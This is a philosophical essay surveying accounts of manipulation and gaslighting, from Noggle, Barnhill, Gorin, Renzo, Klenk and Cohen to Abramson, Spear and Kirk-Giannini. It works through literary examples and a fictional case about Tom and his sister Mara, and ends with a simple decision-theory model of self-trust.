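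Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides that a state of mind is faulty. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's. On their view, Iago manipulates Othello because Iago knows that Desdemona is innocent. Had he sincerely believed in the affair, he would have been passing on a mistake. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which requires the state of mind to actually be faulty. That standard may count honestly mistaken people as manipulators, while the influencer's standard excuses the self-righteous. If Mike really thinks that a daughter who worries her parents ought to feel terrible, then on Noggle's view he hasn't manipulated Janice, however unreasonable her guilt. Barnhill therefore has to stipulate that Mike himself considers the guilt excessive. Although Iago's blame depends on what he believed, what Othello needs to correct depends on whether there was an affair.

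Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. If Mike had slipped Janice a drug that made her more agreeable, he would have distorted her thinking but, in Barnhill's view, not manipulated her. She also excludes plain lying and intimidation, and concedes that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc. Cohen agrees with her about lying. Suppose a stranger asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market, and the man says he has no clue because he doesn't want a conversation. He has lied, but he isn't trying to steer the stranger. Tom's forgery goes further, since he wrote it to steer Mara and built it around her school grades.

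Barnhill's last change concerns self-interest. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions such as invading Iraq will get him re-elected, and Bush invades for that reason. The adviser has encouraged excessive self-interest, but he seems only to have given advice. Barnhill therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it produces a kind of fault that typically works against the target's interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has still manipulated him on this definition, because doing things to please someone who flirts isn't typically in a person's interests, even though it benefits this patient.

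### Pressure short of coercion

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail cause trouble for the trickery test because they need not involve false beliefs. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times in a week, for example, need not deceive her parents about anything. A test based on pressure fits these cases more naturally. On this view, Faden, Beauchamp and King's disapproving doctor manipulates his patient by making it awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult, to refuse the drug. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that manipulation becomes coercion once the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

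Manipulation and coercion can be very close. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has made. Klenk treats this as a paradigm of manipulation. But Mark has made a threat, and if Carola eats because she believes it, he also seems to meet Nozick's conditions for coercion.

Pressure can't be a test for all manipulation, since the forged letter involves none. Most of the test's defenders accept this and claim only that pressure short of coercion is *enough* to count as manipulation.

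Even that may be too much. Barnhill imagines two strangers at a clearance sale who grab the same coat from the $10 rack. One glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation and thinks it differs from manipulation, because the stranger has overpowered the other shopper's will. She cites the political theorist Robert Goodin's remark that manipulators undermine resistance instead of overcoming it.

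Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, also thought it required more than pressure. He defined a manipulator as someone who either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. His example, which Barnhill retells, is a wife who wants her husband, Jones, to miss his weekly poker game. She comes in wearing a see-through nightie and starts playing with his shirt buttons. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him, and she admits it at once. She hasn't deceived or threatened him, but she has picked a desire she expects him to give in to. Rudinow's definition covers both her and Iago, but it doesn't explain why people call two such different methods manipulation.

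### Pressure as a kind of mistake

Noggle's 2025 book offers an explanation, the Mistake Account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that all manipulators work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery gets her to adopt a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets her to act against her own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. The teenager's parents still think the phone is a bad idea, but at the fortieth request they buy it to get a quiet evening.

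Pressure may not always work that way. Barnhill describes a couple discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent agrees so as not to disappoint them. Cohen, arguing against a version of the idea that Noggle published in 2020, thinks this is clearly manipulation. But agreeing was sensible once the children had cheered, so the reluctant parent made no mistake. In another of Cohen's cases, a man can't bring himself to choose the option that is plainly best by his own standards. A friend who wants him to decide before it is too late badgers him until he shouts "Okay, okay, okay" and takes it. The pressure got him to act on his own judgment, which is the opposite of weakness of will.

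Noggle could reply that the partner who called the children changed what the other parent had reason to do, much as an employer does by offering overtime pay. That is plausible for the camping trip but less so for the badgered man, whose reasons stayed the same throughout. Cohen's broader worry is that giving way isn't always a mistake, because getting on with other people requires some readiness to do it even when it isn't strictly the best choice.

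Even if the account doesn't cover every case, it suggests that it is useful to ask people who gave in whether they thought at the time that giving in was the best thing to do. Parents who answer no were acting against their own judgment. If they answer yes, because the arguments were ruining everyone's week, they gave in to make the nagging stop, and their position is more like Mara's when Tom threatened to keep her wages.

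### Working on a mind and arranging a situation

Noggle's reply about the camping trip relies on a distinction that philosophers often illustrate with Smith, Rudinow's malingerer. Smith got his bed in the psychiatric clinic by fooling the police and leaving the admitting officer no practical way to refuse him.

On the trickery test, Smith manipulated the police, because he gave them a false belief, but not the officer, who had no false beliefs or misplaced emotions and made the best decision available. Many people would still say that Smith manipulated both. The political scientist William Riker wrote a book about the second method, which he called "heresthetic" and described as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering and amendments designed to defeat a bill. Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for influences on the target's mind.

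It is hard to say exactly where manipulating someone's situation ends and manipulating her mind begins. Asking whether the manipulator changes something outside the target's head misclassifies two familiar cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Iago moves a handkerchief, which changes the world around Othello, but he does it to corrupt Othello's mind. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the target's options, yet this seems at least as direct an interference with her mind as moving a handkerchief.

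Barnhill draws a better line, between manipulating a *person* and manipulating a *situation*. Someone manipulates a person by getting her to respond badly, whether he works on her directly or through her surroundings. He manipulates a situation by changing it until the response he wants is the right one. Othello responds badly to the handkerchief, because it isn't evidence of an affair. The admitting officer responds well to a situation that Smith has rigged. So Smith interfered with the police's reasoning but not the officer's. The remedies also differ, because the police need the truth about Smith, while the officer needs a clinic that can turn him away.

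### Failing to track reasons

Gorin looks mainly at the influencer. He notes that an honest persuader who realises halfway through that his argument is unsound will normally stop, even if the listener is going along with it. A manipulator uses reasons for their effect on the listener, so he has no such reason to stop. Gorin calls this a failure to track reasons.

In the published definition that Cohen quotes, a manipulator deliberately influences someone to do something, without coercion, and at least one of these is true:

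1. He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates him.
3. Her sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act for some other reason.
4. He uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

The forged letter meets the third condition if Tom thinks Mara would be better off at home, and the first if he doesn't. The definition also covers people who give only good reasons. In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. Until then he gives her only sound arguments and sensible advice, so that she will believe him when he lies. If she later reads his journal, she can reasonably say that he was manipulating her for the whole two months.

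Cohen objects that Gorin's definition covers far too much. Someone who pats a discouraged colleague on the shoulder uses a means that doesn't track reasons, and nobody would call that manipulation. He also describes two people on a bad date who fill the silence with abstract arguments, without caring whether the arguments are any good, and who each go home with a couple of badly founded beliefs. This example is weaker, because Gorin requires deliberate influence and neither person is trying to convince the other of anything.

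In a third example, David hopes that Dina will come to a party and bring her friend, whom he wants to date. If Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says that she would make useful contacts there, Cohen sees no manipulation. But Cohen thinks David does manipulate Dina if he seeks her out to tell her the same thing, knowing that she is attracted to him. Gorin's four conditions can't explain the difference, because David's motive and advice are the same in both cases. Gorin could reply that David manipulates Dina both times, but that it hardly matters in the first case.

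That answer has an awkward result if Tom sticks to the facts only to keep his bookkeeper. He has then manipulated Mara under the second condition, even though nothing distorted her thinking.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, avoids this result by looking at the target as well. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with his target's efforts to respond to her reasons. He wants her either to fail to do what she has reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. He also needs her to keep thinking and choosing, because he uses those abilities. In Renzo's words, "our practical agency is coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". For example, Othello's refusal to condemn his wife without proof would normally protect her, but Iago exploits it by supplying false evidence.

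By Renzo's test, Tom isn't manipulating when he sticks to the facts, whatever his motives, but he is when he uses the letter. The test's weak point is that "reasons" is ambiguous. When Mara read the letter, she responded well to the reasons she thought she had but badly to the ones she really had. The parents who buy the phone may have a good reason as tired people but a bad one as parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that tests of this type are hard to evaluate until their defenders say which reasons count.

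### Not caring how the influence works

Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to care about. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it helps the target see her reasons. The test is whether he would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons to her. Klenk adds a second condition, that the chosen method does reveal reasons, and counts anyone who fails either condition as a manipulator. Taken literally, the second condition would make a sincere teacher a manipulator if his diagram only confused the class, so the account has to rely mainly on the first.

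The carelessness test covers both trickery and pressure. Iago doesn't care whether Othello sees his situation clearly, and Mark doesn't care whether Carola sees hers when he tells her to eat her lunch. The test also covers people who don't realise what they are doing. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she feels don't pay her enough attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Her case is a problem for Noggle's 1996 account because she isn't trying to make anyone fall short of an ideal, but it fits Klenk's because she just wants attention and doesn't care how she gets it. Since the test doesn't require an intention to mislead, some philosophers also see it as a way to judge software.

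Like Gorin's, this test counts a lot of ordinary behavior as manipulation. Parents who want a toddler to wear a coat do whatever works, and so do lovers who want to be forgiven. Klenk accepts that they are manipulating but denies that manipulation is always wrong. He adds that revealing reasons doesn't require argument, because feelings can also help people see what they have reason to do. So by his test, a parent who asks a child how she would feel if somebody took her toy is not manipulating her.

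Klenk's test is harsher on Tom. It counts him as a manipulator even when he tells the truth about the night shifts, if he would have forged a letter had the truth not worked. That seems a fair description of Tom, and Mara has good reason to be wary of him. But that is no reason to doubt her decision, which was as well informed as if a disinterested friend had told her the same facts.

### A concept without a sharp boundary

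Cohen has counterexamples to most of these tests. In one, Daphne badly wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne talks her into B, lets her get used to it, then persuades her to move to C and finally to D. Each step seems reasonable to Gabby, and she never learns there was a plan. Cohen says Daphne manipulated her without leading her astray at any point.

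He concludes that no definition will work. Manipulation is what philosophers call a cluster concept. There are clear examples, and other cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble them. Felicia Ackerman reached a similar view in 1995. In Cohen's version, to see an influence as manipulation is to see the influencer as operating the target like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists six features that make this comparison apt:

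- The influencer intends to work on the target in this machine-like way.
- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- He isn't open about what he is doing.
- The effects are unwelcome to her.
- The influence departs from what people would expect in that situation.

None of the features is essential, and several come in degrees. Iago has all six, while the grumpy man who lies about the market has hardly any. David has more of them when he seeks Dina out than when he answers her question, so this view can explain why the two conversations seem different.

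An obvious objection is that a list like this can't settle a dispute, because two people can agree on every feature of the surgeon's conduct and still disagree about whether there are enough of them to count as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk reply, adapting a point from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists can study mountains even though there is no exact point at which a hill becomes a mountain. This is more reassuring for philosophers than for a court or complaints panel that has to decide a borderline case.

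### Comparing the tests on five cases

In the table, hidden framing refers to the surgeon's choice of the survival rate, the guilt trip to Mike's campaign against the Brazil holiday, nagging to the case of the teenager, and false evidence to Tom's forged letter. Few philosophers discuss all five cases, so many of the answers are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Hidden framing | Iago | Guilt trip | Nagging | False evidence |
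|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read literally | No, the patient still deliberates | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, if Janice sees what Mike is doing | No | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996) | Yes, if the surgeon thinks the wording distorts his judgment | Yes | Yes, if Mike thinks the guilt excessive | No | Yes, though Barnhill excludes plain lies |
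| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency turned against itself (Renzo) | Yes, if he consents for the wrong reason | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Unclear, since giving in may be reasonable | Yes, if the real facts supply the reasons |
| Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | Yes, if it leads him into a mistake | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes, if the parents act against their own judgment | Yes |
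| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes, if she cares only that it works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Borderline | Clear case | Fairly clear | Borderline, since it is open and expected | Less clear than Iago, because it is mostly a lie |

The trickery test with the objective standard is the most helpful for finding out what changed a decision, because it points to particular beliefs and feelings that people can check against the facts and correct. If there was pressure, the Mistake Account adds the question of whether the target acted against her own judgment.

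An accusation against the influencer requires different evidence, which has to show what he believed and cared about. Noggle's 1996 version, Gorin's definition and Klenk's test are therefore more suitable. The best evidence available is often what he did when a good reason failed, or what he had prepared in case it did.

The hidden-influence test suits adverts, forms and shop layouts, because their designers can disclose what they are doing and see whether it still works. Lawmakers need a narrower test that officials can enforce. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. When people agree on what happened but disagree about whether to call it manipulation, Barnhill has more recently suggested that they identify the feature that prompted the charge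 and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Any test for damage to the target's thinking depends partly on her own account of it. Mara can explain what she believed when she read the forged letter and whether she would have enrolled without it, but after months of gaslighting, she may no longer trust her own answers.

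## Was the person led to distrust their own judgment? Tests for gaslighting

After Tom has spent a summer moving his sister Mara's invoices, asking her what happened may not help much. She may say that nobody misled her, that she has become forgetful and that Tom has been patient about it. An outsider therefore has to look at what Tom told her about her own mind, what grounds he had for saying it, and why she believed him. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these matters.

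### *Gas Light* and *Pat and Mike*

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light*, which opened in London in 1938. In the play, Jack Manningham tells his wife, Bella, that he is going out for the evening, then secretly searches the apartment above theirs for jewels. When he lights the gas up there, the lights in Bella's rooms dim. She notices, and he tells her she can't trust her own eyes. A police detective helps her find out what he is doing.

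In the 1944 film, Gregory has murdered Paula's aunt, and he marries Paula because he thinks the aunt's jewels are still in the house. He wants Paula to believe she is mad so that he can get her out of the way. He denies what she sees and hears, and suggests that she is overtired and that her memory is failing. He also makes it look as if she has been hiding and stealing things, for example by slipping his watch into her purse at a public performance. She didn't take anything, so she can't remember doing it, and Gregory treats this as further proof that her memory has gone.

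*Pat and Mike*, a 1952 comedy, offers a case with no planted evidence. Pat hopes to make a career of golf, but her fiancé, Collier, would rather she gave it up, married him and ran a household. When she narrowly loses a tournament, partly because of how he behaved, he suggests bringing the wedding forward. He says she has worked long enough and asks what she is trying to prove. Pat says she feels like a flop he is rescuing and would prefer to wait. He asks her to let him take charge. When she says she has to be in charge of herself, he asks what good that is. She wants time to think it over, and he tells her to make sure she doesn't "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

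Collier undermines Pat's confidence that she can run her own life when she already has little, though he never tells her that she is imagining things. *Tightlacing and Abusive Normative Address* uses "tightlacing" for treatment that attacks a person's basic sense of who she is and of her right to live accordingly, and contrasts it with gaslighting, which attacks her trust in her own ability to judge what is true. Both descriptions seem to fit Collier, who says "that's right" when Pat asks whether he thinks of her as just the little woman.

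### Leaving someone nowhere to stand

Kate Abramson discusses both films in a 2014 article that later philosophers of gaslighting mostly build on or argue with. In her view, gaslighters can't tolerate disagreement from certain people, usually those close to them. Winning one argument isn't enough, because the other person could disagree again. The gaslighter therefore tries to undermine her so thoroughly that "she has nowhere left to stand from which to disagree", in a passage that Andrew Spear quotes in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*. In *On Gaslighting* (2024), Abramson says the gaslighter wants his target both to feel incapable of sound judgment and to be incapable of it.

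Collier wants Pat to agree that he should be the one to decide. When Tom threatened Mara over the wages, he only needed her to stay, whatever she thought about it.

Abramson thinks gaslighters get this agreement through manipulative threats. Remarks such as "that's crazy" and "don't be paranoid" are blunt assertions that don't invite discussion. If the target produces evidence, the gaslighter ignores it and broadens his attack to her motives and abilities. She gives in because she might otherwise lose something, such as the relationship. Collier never says he will leave Pat, but he lets her fear it by cutting the conversation short. Abramson argues that if a gaslighter were only asking his target to take his word for something, he would not need threats.

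Coercion can look like gaslighting, but a coercer usually needs only obedience. Pat could agree to an early wedding to keep Collier, but it would be much harder for her to make herself *believe* for that reason that she can't manage her own life.

### A disagreement about one's own mind

Spear accepts most of Abramson's account but thinks she underrates the role of reasons. A threat can explain why Pat stops arguing, but it doesn't fully explain why she would change her opinion of herself. To do that, she also has to find Collier's grasp of the situation credible.

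Gregory gives Paula ordinary reasons to suspect her memory. Objects keep turning up where she doesn't remember putting them, and a husband she trusts says she has been forgetful, so her suspicion is sensible. She doesn't know that Gregory has manufactured the evidence. Spear sees no reason to deny that this is gaslighting, even if Gregory never plays on her emotions. Threats can still help a gaslighter by making it harder for the target to judge how reliable he is.

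A gaslighter who tells someone that she isn't seeing a situation properly implies that he sees it at least somewhat better, even if he offers no evidence. If she seriously doubted this, he might still control her behavior, but he couldn't change her view of herself. Gaslighting therefore depends on trust, and Spear expects to find it between partners, friends and colleagues, and between employers and employees.

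Spear compares the target's position to a standard problem about disagreement. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get different answers. Some philosophers think both should become less confident, while others think each may reasonably stick to her own answer. Paula has a harder problem, because she and Gregory disagree about whether her mind is working. She can't settle that by consulting her memory, since Gregory has called it into question. To keep trusting herself, she has to stop seeing her husband as a sincere and reliable judge.

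Spear draws on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski to explain when deferring to others is reasonable. People can't prove that their own faculties are reliable without using them, so they are entitled to trust themselves without proof, but they can lose that entitlement. Suppose doctors diagnose someone with early Alzheimer's disease, and her friends remind her of recent lapses that fit the diagnosis. Spear thinks it would be arrogant of her to ignore them. Even then, she should distrust herself only as far as the evidence of impairment justifies.

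On Spear's view, only evidence can justify losing trust in one's judgment as a whole, not the wish to save a relationship or avoid a scene. Someone who gives up her judgment for the sake of a marriage loses her means of telling whether the marriage is worth it. Smaller concessions may be harmless, such as accepting a friend's version of last night's party to avoid an argument, although Spear is uneasy even about that if the person actually changes her belief.

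By this rule, Pat has poor grounds for doubting herself. She has lost one close tournament, which Collier made harder for her, and she is afraid of losing him. Paula seems to have much better grounds. Spear admits that a skilful gaslighter can make self-distrust look like the reasonable response, but suggests Paula might still trust herself. Spear takes this argument from Robert Pasnau, who thinks self-trust is valuable in itself and can outweigh some contrary evidence. But an Alzheimer's patient could use the same argument to dismiss her doctors. Paula would do better to look for evidence that doesn't come from Gregory, which is hard while he controls so much of what she sees.

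### Gaslighting without a plan

Gregory has a plan, and Collier at least knows what he wants. Another of Abramson's examples, now known as Skeptical Peers, doesn't mention anyone's aims. It comes from a blog about women's experiences in philosophy. A graduate student tried to explain to fellow students why she felt that people ostracized or ignored her because of her gender. They asked for examples, then went through them one by one to show that she had misinterpreted what happened or overreacted, and she ended up changing fields.

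Abramson allows that gaslighters may not be conscious of their aims, so she could say that the students had an underlying wish to silence their target. McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, objects that underlying desires are hard to detect, even for the people who have them. Kirk-Giannini's account, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, doesn't depend on the gaslighter's desires and focuses on the dilemma the target faces. Bella must either believe Jack and conclude that something is badly wrong with the way she forms beliefs, or refuse to believe him and probably destroy their marriage.

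Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, restates a definition built on this dilemma. An influencer gaslights a target about some claim if and only if:

1. He intentionally communicates the claim to her.
2. She knows, and he is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, she has good reason to believe she lacks basic competence in some area of judgment.
3. He does not have a true belief, justified well enough for knowledge, either in the claim or in her lack of that competence.
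4. She gives his word significant weight.

Tom meets all four conditions when he tells Mara that she has been muddled for a while. He would meet them even if he had no wish to undermine her, because the only intention they require is to communicate the claim.

The students in Skeptical Peers can meet the conditions too. They told the woman that she had misread her own experiences. Anyone can misread one slight, but if she had misread all of them, she would have good reason to think she couldn't tell how people were treating her. If she also took the students' opinions seriously, whether they gaslit her depends on the third condition. If the slights were real, the students' claim was false, and they gaslit her even if they were only being contrary. If she had imagined the slights and the students had solid evidence of it, they were correcting her. If she had imagined them and the students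 were merely guessing, the definition oddly implies that they gaslit her even though they were right.

Well-meaning people can also meet the conditions. Suppose Tom tells an aunt that Mara is losing her grip, and the worried aunt tells Mara she has become terribly forgetful. By Kirk-Giannini's definition, the aunt has gaslit Mara if Mara takes her opinion seriously. McDonald would say she hasn't, because a gaslighter must misrepresent something on purpose. On McDonald's account, the misrepresentation must also function to undermine the target's trust in her own faculties, but the gaslighter need not intend to undermine it.

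Mara has as much reason to give up the belief she got from her aunt as the one she got from Tom, so Kirk-Giannini's definition is more useful for understanding what happened to her. McDonald's is safer to use when accusing someone, because it excludes honest mistakes. Kirk-Giannini accepts that people can gaslight by accident, and recommends that before challenging someone's account of her own experience, people ask who is in a better position to know. On this view, colleagues who brush aside a woman's report of harassment may be gaslighting her without manipulating her. That conflicts with the common view, which Rosenhagen shares in *Gaslighting as Normative Manipulation* (2026), that gaslighting is a kind of manipulation.

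### How serious the challenge has to be

Kirk-Giannini put the word "basic" in the second condition to keep out ordinary disagreements. If one palaeontologist tells another that her theory of why the dinosaurs died out is implausible, he gives her some reason to doubt herself, but he isn't gaslighting her. Explaining an extinction takes advanced skills, and he hasn't questioned anything as basic as her sight or memory.

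*Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill, 2024) gives a more detailed version of Skeptical Peers that poses a problem for this restriction. The student, Paula, uses complicated statistics to show that people are discriminating against her. Her fellow students know she is right, but they tell her she can't follow the statistics because women, though they have all the basic competences, lack some advanced ones that only men have. She begins to wonder whether anyone has discriminated against her at all. This looks like a clear case of gaslighting, but the definition excludes it because the students have questioned only an advanced skill.

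Hill then uses Kirk-Giannini's own reasoning to argue against the definition. The original story doesn't include the students' intentions, and Kirk-Giannini took this to suggest that intentions don't matter to our verdict. It also doesn't include which skill the students questioned. If the woman who wrote the blog post revealed that the skill was statistics, nobody would conclude that her peers hadn't gaslit her.

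Kirk-Giannini agrees, and the 2025 version of the definition drops "basic". It still excludes the palaeontologist, because it requires what Kirk-Giannini calls a strong challenge, a claim that would be good evidence of incompetence if it were true. Competent palaeontologists can be wrong about extinctions, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But someone who looks at a large yellow vase in perfect conditions and takes it for blue probably has something wrong with her eyesight. Telling a person who can see the vase clearly that it is blue is therefore a strong challenge, even if it is done only once. Kirk-Giannini thinks this is why the clearest cases of gaslighting so often involve basic abilities.

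Hill's students make a strong challenge because their claim that women can't do advanced statistics implies that Paula can't. If they had said only that she must have made a mistake somewhere, Kirk-Giannini would call it bullshitting, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without caring about the truth.

Kirk-Giannini leaves open exactly what makes a challenge strong. This matters in Mara's case because most of Tom's claims are weak on their own. Everybody misfiles an invoice or forgets a conversation now and then. But by August he has made dozens of these claims, and together they would be excellent evidence of a failing memory if they were true. Skeptical Peers follows the same pattern, with one incident after another explained away. It therefore makes sense to judge the whole series, since a visitor who heard only the latest argument about an invoice would probably think it trivial.

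### Doubting what happened and doubting what to call it

Some gaslighting leaves the target's memory intact. In *Are you gaslighting me?*, Munch-Jurisic distinguishes deception, which is what Gregory does, from deflation, which plays down an event without necessarily denying it. In one of Abramson's examples, a senior academic slaps a junior colleague on the bottom. When she reports it, one colleague asks her to have some sympathy for an old man and another tells her not to be so sensitive, but neither denies that he did it.

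McDonald describes a related distinction by Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky. First-order gaslighting makes people doubt their interpretation of an event without making them doubt the concepts they used to interpret it. Second-order gaslighting makes them doubt the interpretation by making them doubt those concepts. If a woman reports sexual harassment and a colleague tells her that the man touched her by accident, the gaslighting is first-order. If the colleague says that something so trivial isn't sexual harassment, it is second-order, because he accepts her account of what happened but denies that she understands the term.

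McDonald finds both kinds of doubt in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. The animals have a rule against sleeping in beds. When the pigs start sleeping in them, the other animals find that the rule on the barn wall now forbids only beds *with sheets*. A pig called Squealer tells them there was never a rule against beds, and that "bed" merely means a place to sleep. The altered rule makes the animals doubt their memory, and Squealer's definition makes them doubt that they know what "bed" means.

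The remedies differ as well. A witness or a dated note can confirm that the man touched her, but to decide whether to call it harassment, she needs a definition that doesn't come from the colleague, perhaps one in her employer's written policy, or a conversation with people who have had similar experiences.

Podosky also counts some sincere remarks as gaslighting. A woman reports that a man brushed against her bottom, and a colleague says in good faith that he is sure it was innocent. Podosky considers this gaslighting if the remark is likely to make her doubt her interpretation because belonging to a socially marginalised group has predisposed her to such doubts. McDonald points out that the colleague may not be to blame, even if remarks like his add up to something harmful. Podosky's condition also has a strange result. Whether Mara's aunt is gaslighting her would depend on whether Mara's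 self-doubt comes from being a woman or only from what Tom has done.

### Losing an argument

Abramson's list of examples of gaslighting begins with Simone de Beauvoir as a student in Paris. One morning in the Luxembourg Gardens, Beauvoir explained her own moral theory to Jean-Paul Sartre, who attacked it. She defended it for three hours before admitting defeat, and noted afterwards that she was no longer sure what she thought, "or even if I think at all".

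Munch-Jurisic thinks this is a mistake. Beauvoir concluded that many of her opinions rested on prejudice and that her reasoning was shaky. She later wrote that discovering she was "one among many" had been a serious matter, but that her future had become more real as well as more difficult. If she had dismissed Sartre's objections as gaslighting, she would have learned nothing from them.

Beauvoir's own opinion doesn't settle the matter, since a person who has been successfully gaslit would also say that her critic was right. Munch-Jurisic concedes that Beauvoir could have benefited from the conversation even if it was gaslighting. Kirk-Giannini's revised definition gives a better reason to doubt that it was. In Beauvoir's account, Sartre attacked her theory, and being wrong about moral philosophy is weak evidence that someone can't think. He also gave her arguments that she could examine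 for herself. If he had told her that she had no head for philosophy, the case would be much closer to Hill's.

Munch-Jurisic worries most about people who have lived with gaslighting for a long time. They can develop a physical and mental habit of expecting it, so that any challenge to their account feels like more gaslighting. Suppose Mara does get to college, and a tutor tells her she has misread a patient's chart. She may tense up and think of Tom. If she decides the tutor is gaslighting her, she misses a correction she needs, and if she reacts this way to everyone, she will become more isolated.

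Feeling gaslit is therefore a reason to look into what happened, but it is not proof of gaslighting. A history of gaslighting is also not a reason to dismiss a new complaint. Someone who tells Mara "You think everybody is gaslighting you" is questioning her judgment again and, like Tom, needs grounds for doing so.

### Telling gaslighting from lies, disagreement and correction

An outsider can combine these accounts into four questions:

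1. Did the influencer question the target's *ability* to perceive, remember or judge, or only something she believed?
2. Did she trust him enough for his opinion to affect how she saw herself?
3. Did he have good grounds, and did they support everything he concluded about her?
4. Did she come to distrust herself because of evidence, or because of what she would lose by disagreeing?

It is gaslighting if he questioned her ability without good grounds and his opinion mattered to her. Answering the fourth question helps to find a remedy. Paula needs to learn that Gregory planted the evidence, while Pat needs a chance to assess her own judgment without her engagement depending on the answer.

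| Case | What the influencer questioned | Grounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's forged letter | Mara's chances of passing the course | None, since Tom invented the figure | Lying |
| The rival palaeontologist | A theory about dinosaurs | Arguments that both can examine | Honest disagreement |
| The Alzheimer's diagnosis | The patient's memory | Medical findings and lapses that friends confirm | Justified correction |
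| The moved invoices | Mara's memory and judgment | None, since Tom staged the lapses | Gaslighting |
| The worried aunt | Mara's memory | Tom's word | Gaslighting for Kirk-Giannini, an honest mistake for McDonald |

A lie can turn into gaslighting if the liar has to defend it. The forged letter left Mara's confidence in her judgment intact. But suppose she rings the college and hears that most students pass. If Tom then says the college must have changed its figures, he is telling another lie, but if he says she must have misheard, as she always does these days, he is beginning to undermine her trust in herself.

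Justified correction is the hardest to tell apart from gaslighting, because a careful gaslighter imitates it. Someone with good grounds can usually name particular incidents, but so can Gregory, so evidence of the incidents needs to come from sources that he doesn't control. Tom tells Mara that everybody has noticed how muddled she is, and if she asks her aunt, the aunt will agree. Mara should ask her aunt what she has seen for herself. If the answer is nothing, the aunt is only repeating what Tom told her. A memory test from a doctor who has never spoken to Tom would be much better evidence.

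The grounds also have to support the whole conclusion. If Mara really had been losing invoices all summer, that would be a good reason for someone to check her filing, and perhaps for her to see the doctor. But Tom would need much more evidence before he could reasonably tell her that she is unable to decide whether to become a nurse.

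## How false beliefs and lost self-trust change goals

Mara stays at the firm whichever method Tom uses, but each method changes a different part of her decision. An example with invented numbers makes the differences easier to see.

### Mara's choice in numbers

Suppose that finishing the nursing course is worth 10 to Mara, failing it is worth 0 and staying at the firm is worth 6. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of finishing, so the expected value of leaving is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. That is more than 6, so she enrols. With these values, she will leave if she thinks her chance of finishing is above 0.6.

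Tom's threat to keep her wages makes leaving worth 3 less to her, whether she passes or fails. Leaving is now worth 5, so she stays, although she still thinks she would probably pass and wants to be a nurse as much as ever.

The forged letter says that four in five students with Mara's grades fail. She thinks she is better prepared than most, so she lowers her estimate of her chance of passing only from 0.8 to 0.5. Leaving is again worth 5. If the letter were genuine and the college had sent it as a fair warning, she would make the same estimate and leaving would still be worth 5.

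Someone who saw only these sums could identify the threat, because it adds a penalty without changing her chances. To tell the warning from the lie, they would have to check the evidence behind the 0.5, including where the failure rate came from and whether it is right.

### Self-trust as a weight

Gaslighting needs one more number. Suppose Tom tells Mara that her chance of finishing is only 0.3, and she averages his estimate with her own. She gives her own view a weight of *w* and his the rest:

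chance of finishing = 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

In spring her *w* is 0.8, so the average is 0.7 and leaving is worth 7. She enrols despite what Tom thinks. By August, after months of misplaced invoices, her *w* has fallen to 0.5, which lowers the average to 0.55 and the value of leaving to 5.5, so she stays. Her choice flips at *w* = 0.6. Tom's estimate was 0.3 all along, and he may even believe it, but he has changed how much his opinion counts in her decision.

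Psychologists measure something similar to *w*, typically in experiments where people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then revise their own. The paper *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* defines the "weight of advice" as the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's. If Mara starts at 0.8, hears 0.3 and settles on 0.55, she has moved halfway, so her weight of advice and her *w* are both 0.5.

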